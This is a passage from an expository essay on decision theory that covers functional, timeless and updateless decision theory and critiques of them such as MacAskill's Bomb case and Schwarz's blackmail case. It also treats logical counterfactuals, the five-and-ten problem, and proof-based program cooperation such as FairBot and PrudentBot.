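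FDT takes its graph, logical node and intervention from TDT, but treats observations as UDT does. In the paper's version of CDT, the agent intervenes on its act and conditions on *x*, so it considers only worlds where it sees *x*. The FDT formula does not condition on *x*. An observation changes only which node the agent intervenes on. An agent that sees heads sets the node for "my output on seeing heads", but still counts the worlds where the coin came up tails. As printed, the formula picks a single act, as UDT 1.0 does. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that picks whole policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

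They show the effect with a version of Newcomb's problem from Drescher's book, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. An FDT agent compares two outputs for the input "full". If it would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the figures are:

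- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It leaves the $1,000 even though it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, and suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the framing. Refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life, whereas nobody feels they owe the predictor anything. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full, which is odd if information is supposed to help an agent decide.

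### Bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, used the same structure but made it worse for the agent to ignore what it sees. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor, who simulated the agent, would have put the bomb there only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict its choices again.

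FDT recommends Left. Judged beforehand, a plan to take Right costs $100 for certain, while a plan to take Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs and the agent burns to death. Left is the better plan unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill considers this recommendation absurd and says it breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act will bring, should choose the act with the best outcome. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would also work, in case someone objects that nobody is ever fully certain.

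Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI at the time, replied under the post that an agent's choice should be judged by the same probabilities used to define the problem. Someone who would take Left almost never meets a bomb. Demski compared complaining about the rare case where they do to complaining about a very favourable bet because it happened to lose. MacAskill had already objected that judging by one's earlier probabilities would make a person order an avocado sandwich after finding out that they prefer hummus. Demski answered with the lesson of Dai's urn, that the best plan by those earlier probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

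The sandwich reply works, but the gambler is a weaker comparison. He can't take back his bet, while the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and walk away. A defender can correctly say that anyone who would walk away never placed the bet. This explains why such a person so often finds a bomb, but it doesn't give them a reason to pick it up.

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of ignoring dominance in such cases, makes the fair point that Bomb adds only more gruesome stakes to counterfactual mugging. Someone who pays Omega after seeing heads has already accepted a certain loss for the sake of a good plan. High stakes can also make CDT look bad, since a CDT agent would take both boxes for one extra cent even if the predictor had reserved eternal bliss for people who took one.

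Another commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the predictor learns nothing from its choice about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so UDT recommends Right. If it saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is simulated or real. A selfish agent might then take Right, reasoning that Left would kill it if it is real, and that its choice has no consequences for itself if it is simulated. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this was harmless for an AI, which need not have such values, but a problem for a theory of how humans should choose.

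### Schwarz's referee report

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report on an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein later presented FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a person can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He also complains that FDT here evaluates an act based on situations in which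 the agent never performs it.

A commenter named James objected that an FDT agent does pay if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay. Paying is then the better plan if he approaches more than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. Schwarz accepted the correction and correctly replied that his case works again if the blackmailer is more reliable.

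Another reader quoted a different defence to Schwarz. It holds that the victim may be only a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's deliberations, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

Schwarz's Procreation case involves a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent stays childless and is happier. Defenders of FDT replied that the father can't have faced exactly the same choice unless his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back through the generations. One added that the comparison is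 unfair because the CDT agent's existence isn't at risk. Schwarz answered that the case doesn't require an infinite line of ancestors, because FDT makes the same recommendation as long as the man has some reason to believe the story about his father. Nobody in the exchange worked through the case with an explicit graph, so it remains less clear than the blackmail case.

One exchange under the report tests the suggestion that framing explains people's intuitions about transparent boxes. As Schwarz reconstructs a reader's example, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and on Friday asks for $9 back. She can't make him pay. She tells him truthfully that she had worked out what FDT would recommend, and would have given him only $10 if it recommended keeping the money. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and returns the $9. Keeping the money here involves neither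 greed over a million dollars nor betrayal of a rescuer, and returning it looks much less attractive than paying the driver.

Schwarz grants that an agent can benefit from being known to refuse blackmail, but he would produce that behaviour by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse, and twins who care about each other's prison sentences will stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma. James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. Changing what the agent wants also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, as Schwarz admits, though he thinks such problems almost never arise.

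The original TDT avoids only some of this criticism. It refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, so it can't be accused of wasting $1,000 there. But in Bomb, the blackmail case and the transparent boxes problem, the agent observes the result of a prediction about its own choice, just as the hitchhiker does when rescued. If a TDT agent recalculates such observations for each possible output, which is how it comes to pay the driver, it can also evaluate Left as if the box were empty, even though it sees a bomb there. If it holds the observations fixed, it takes Right and pays the blackmailer, but it no longer has a reason to pay the driver.

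### Rational acts and useful commitments

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT on the grounds that the agent's choice and the predictor's prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill can accept that this is true in Bomb and still ask why it should matter to someone who can see the bomb.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog presses that question with a new case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if he predicts that they will cut off their own leg thirty years later. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, even though by then it can't affect whether the person was woken. Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the suggestion that the person deciding might be the predictor's simulation, arguing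 that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious person knows they aren't it. The post adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the person outside.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it would be useful to be the sort of person who cuts off the leg, but denies that cutting it off is rational. MacAskill similarly suggests using CDT to assess acts and characters separately, so that defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

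*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides by accepting that distinction. It treats ignoring an observation as a way of staying true to one's past self. Everyone agrees that it is beneficial to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. So a person should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been best to have committed to. They then pay the driver and take Left in Bomb, without having to believe that either act is rational when the moment comes. The essay cites the philosopher Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" as the closest academic theory it finds. In that theory, agents should act as they would have committed themselves to act.

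This is a good reason to make the commitment, but it doesn't give someone who never made it a reason to take Left. A commenter on MacAskill's post had pointed out in 2019 that a selfish person facing the bomb can agree that a binding promise to take Left would have been wise, and still take Right because they never made one. UDT and FDT recommend Left to that person too, but the essay's argument supports this only for people who committed beforehand.

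The essay also separates two questions that FDT answers together: whether to update on one's observations, and what would have been different if one had chosen differently. An agent could stop updating and still use EDT's conditional probabilities or CDT's interventions to answer the second question. Even an agent that always keeps its commitments needs to know which predictions would have changed if it had chosen differently.

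## Deciding what depends on the computation

TDT and FDT both start from a diagram showing which events depend on the agent's computation, but neither includes a method for drawing it. Such a method would need a test for whether two processes run the same computation. It would also need an account of logical counterfactuals, so that an agent could work out what would follow from an output it provably doesn't give.

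### Which processes count as the same computation

Levinstein and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between two implementations of the same mathematical function, which give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons. Exact copies of a program have this link. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors don't have it with the people they predict. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. A predictor who knows only a player's nationality can beat chance without representing anyone's reasoning. FDT would seem to treat this as a mere correlation, like the one between chewing gum and the gene, and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

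One answer is that a Scot should take both boxes here, since doing so changes neither his nationality nor the prediction. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept this answer, but he also argued in the comments on the post that the choice and the prediction might still be somewhat linked. Suppose a Scot takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If he had chosen differently, the other readers might have too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on. FDT's advice would then depend on how many people reason alike and how similar their reasoning is, and the theory has no way to measure either.

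MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere. If a brain lesion makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But the money could instead appear because someone inspects the lesion and fills the box accordingly. As this go-between becomes more sophisticated, it must at some point change from a link in a causal chain into a predictor, and FDT then recommends taking one box. A commenter replied that good choices often switch suddenly, as when a tiny price rise sends a traveller to a different hotel. That is a fair answer to the complaint about abruptness, but the traveller knows which quantity to compare, while FDT doesn't specify one.

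MacAskill's more basic objection is that no physical fact settles which algorithm a process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, which is a different algorithm. If it means "positive", the calculator runs the same algorithm in another notation. The circuits are identical either way, so whether a predictor has run the player's algorithm depends on how someone interprets the outputs. If any interpretation counts, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and an agent using FDT would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

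One commenter answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns either into the other, and that the problem itself shows which translation matters. If a French simulation outputs "deux boîtes" and the predictor responds by leaving the box empty, that output means taking two boxes. This deals with differences in notation, but it doesn't rule out accidental matches like the economy. Demski replied that anyone who thinks minds are computations also needs facts about which computations are running, for example to judge whether an organism is suffering. He agreed that a good account must not find many different algorithms in every object, and he considered this requirement one of the main obstacles to developing such an account.

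### Graph surgery

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to formalize the reasoning. The first, graph surgery, is TDT's own method of intervening on a logical node. It requires first finding the algorithms in a model of the world, which is difficult. A detailed model might describe molecules, and an opponent might run the agent's algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code.

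Finding every exact copy still wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate. A person can draw the right diagram, with arrows from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness to the opponent's move. A procedure that looks only for exact copies of the algorithm would find none and defect. Opponents who rely on a rough model of the agent are even harder to handle, because their code may contain no reference to the agent's algorithm.

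Altair conceded that placing logical nodes was not yet algorithmic, but he outlined what a mature TDT agent would do. It would examine every node in its diagram, group those that result from the same calculation, and give each group a logical node. He compared the difficulty to the symbol grounding problem in AI, the question of how symbols get their meaning. The rules for processing nodes are clear, but it is less clear what the nodes stand for.

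### Why ordinary logic doesn't supply the counterfactuals

An agent with a complete list of its copies would still have to work out what would follow from each possible output. Traditional models make this easy by placing the agent outside its environment, with a known relationship between its acts and their results. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties for agents that are part of the world they reason about. If such an agent is deterministic, taking any option but one would contradict facts about its own code.

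In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, as an example, that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Arithmetic proves that it is, so the statement "the sum is 7336 or the Moon is made of cheese" is true. But the supposition rules out the first half, so the Moon must be made of cheese. The same steps prove any other statement. MacAskill adds that if he tries to imagine a world where the sum is different, either all of mathematics changes, and physics with it, or every statement is true. Imagining either world doesn't help anyone decide which box to choose.

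Schwarz asks why an FDT agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary claim that could be true. This removes the contradiction, but the agent must still work out what else, such as a prediction or a gene, would be different if it were that kind of agent.

### The five-and-ten problem

Another approach replaces the diagram with proofs. The agent knows its own code and the code of its environment, and it looks for proofs about what it gets if it performs each act. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

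Consider the statement M: "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of M exists. The agent finds it and takes $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of M is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of M is true as well.
4. Therefore, if M is provable, M is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by examining the code.
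5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. So M is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, by a reader who doubted the argument, sets out a version of it. This version doesn't require a faulty proof system, because M really is true. The mistake is to treat M as a forecast of what would happen if the agent took $10. Treating the act as an intervention from outside would fix this case, since an agent made to take $10 would get $10. But that is CDT's method, and it would again ignore the agent's copies.

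### Proof search

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt, a proof-based form of UDT, avoids the trap by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that the outcome follows if the agent's algorithm returns a given policy. It returns the first policy for which such a proof exists, and moves to the next outcome if no policy has one.

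In Retro Blackmail, the agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. There is a proof that refusing to pay leads to losing nothing, because the instance of the algorithm that the researcher examines would refuse too. There is no such proof for paying, so the agent refuses. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, since a valid proof must already take them into account, whatever language they are written in.

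With the two bills, the search first looks for an act that provably yields $10, and taking the $10 bill does. A misleading proof that taking $5 yields $10 could exist only if the system could prove that the agent doesn't take $5. But if the search settled on that proof, the agent would take $5, and the system would have proved a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein credit the general version of this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014). The agent therefore chooses the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

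This protection applies only when the search evaluates the algorithm that is running it. Suppose policies High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the search to assess a trivial program that always returns Low. The system proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3, and the search may therefore name Med as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and whether logical implication is the right notion of a counterfactual.

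The method also assumes a device that can always tell whether a proof exists. No computer can do this, though the method's inventors wanted to define a good choice, not write a practical program. The method can't handle chance either, because it needs proofs of definite outcomes. Being able to predict others can also hurt the agent, as in a game Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

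Using probabilities instead of proofs would allow for chance, but it brings back a problem with EDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best act only if cosmic rays damage it. Given that it takes this act, it has probably been damaged and would pay for a reset, so it might conclude that the act is bad. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in agents that get their probabilities for mathematical claims from a simulated betting market. A trader in the market can make an act look bad without losing anything, because the agent then never takes it. One attempted fix makes the agent occasionally try every act at random. The equivalent for proof-based agents, the "chicken rule", makes an agent perform any act that it proves it won't perform.

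### Cooperation by proof

Programs can sometimes cooperate without any logical counterfactuals. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it form a program equilibrium because they cooperate with each other, and if either player submitted a different program, the remaining copy would defect.

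*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and objects that it defects against a version of itself whose code differs even slightly. A program can also check the text more loosely. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament where many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubted that this quite made sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is not a solution either, because two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever.

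Slepnev found a better method in 2010. The program now known as FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it unless its proof system proves falsehoods. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates. The same holds in reverse.
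2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each finds a proof and cooperates.

The same theorem that led an agent to take $5 now leads two FairBots to cooperate. It doesn't lead them both to defect because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. The programs needn't look alike. For example, *ai cooperation in practice* describes a hypothetical pair, one built by humans and the other by a crystalline alien. Barasz and colleagues show that even FairBots with different proof systems can cooperate if the systems share enough basic logic.

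FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, but doesn't check whether it would do so even if FairBot defected. FairBot therefore gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. For this reason, Altair says that Slepnev's program is "not a true instantiation of TDT". Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a facetious example: a person with a cold could regard the virus as cooperating by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return.

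Their improved program, PrudentBot, has a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. For that test, PrudentBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and ruling out such a proof requires the extra assumption. The programs behave as follows:

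| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot. No program can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot.

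These theorems support TDT's claim that selfish agents can cooperate in a single round, without identical code or anyone drawing a diagram. But FairBot and PrudentBot follow fixed rules written for the prisoner's dilemma. They don't compare what would follow from each of their possible outputs, so they provide no logical counterfactuals. Altair left open whether a program of this kind could capture TDT. A follower of CDT could also choose to submit FairBot, because submitting it causes an opponent who reads the code to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues say their results show only that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. The programs need perfect access to each other's code and perhaps impossibly long computations.

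In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and check their results in the proof-checking language Lean. They show what happens when a length-limited FairBot, which they call DupocBot, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping the words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail at every length limit, so DupocBot defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default.

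Duclaux and colleagues also prove that reading code helps only if it reveals how the other program will behave. If each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, program equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. TDT's argument for cooperating with a twin doesn't depend on reading code during the game, but the agent must know that the other player is its twin.

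### Learning the diagram from experience

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, ask how each kind of agent could learn what its theory requires it to know. An EDT agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they choose and receive. A CDT agent can run a randomised trial, assigning acts to similar agents in a way no predictor could foresee. An FDT agent would need an experiment that changes what a piece of source code does everywhere it runs. There is no known way, even in principle, to find out by experiment what would happen if the code shared by twins compiled differently, although such a case is easy to imagine. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

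They suggest that an updateless form of EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It chooses the policy that would be the best news, so it needs only ordinary correlations. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the second box's contents are visible, and cooperates with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. They find that it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. The smoking lesion matters for TDT because Yudkowsky used the chewing-gum version as an example of a problem that TDT gets right and EDT gets wrong.

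*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also takes the evidential route. Its idealised agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can learn that similar agents behave similarly. Two agents are similar to the extent that their programs can be described more briefly together than separately. An agent that considers simpler worlds more probable will therefore expect some similarity between itself and others from the start. Because this similarity comes in degrees, it can cover MacAskill's rough predictors without a decision about whether they run exactly the same algorithm. An agent can cooperate with its twin because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate. But it follows EDT, so it still faces the question of which correlations should count when its choice can't affect what they reveal.
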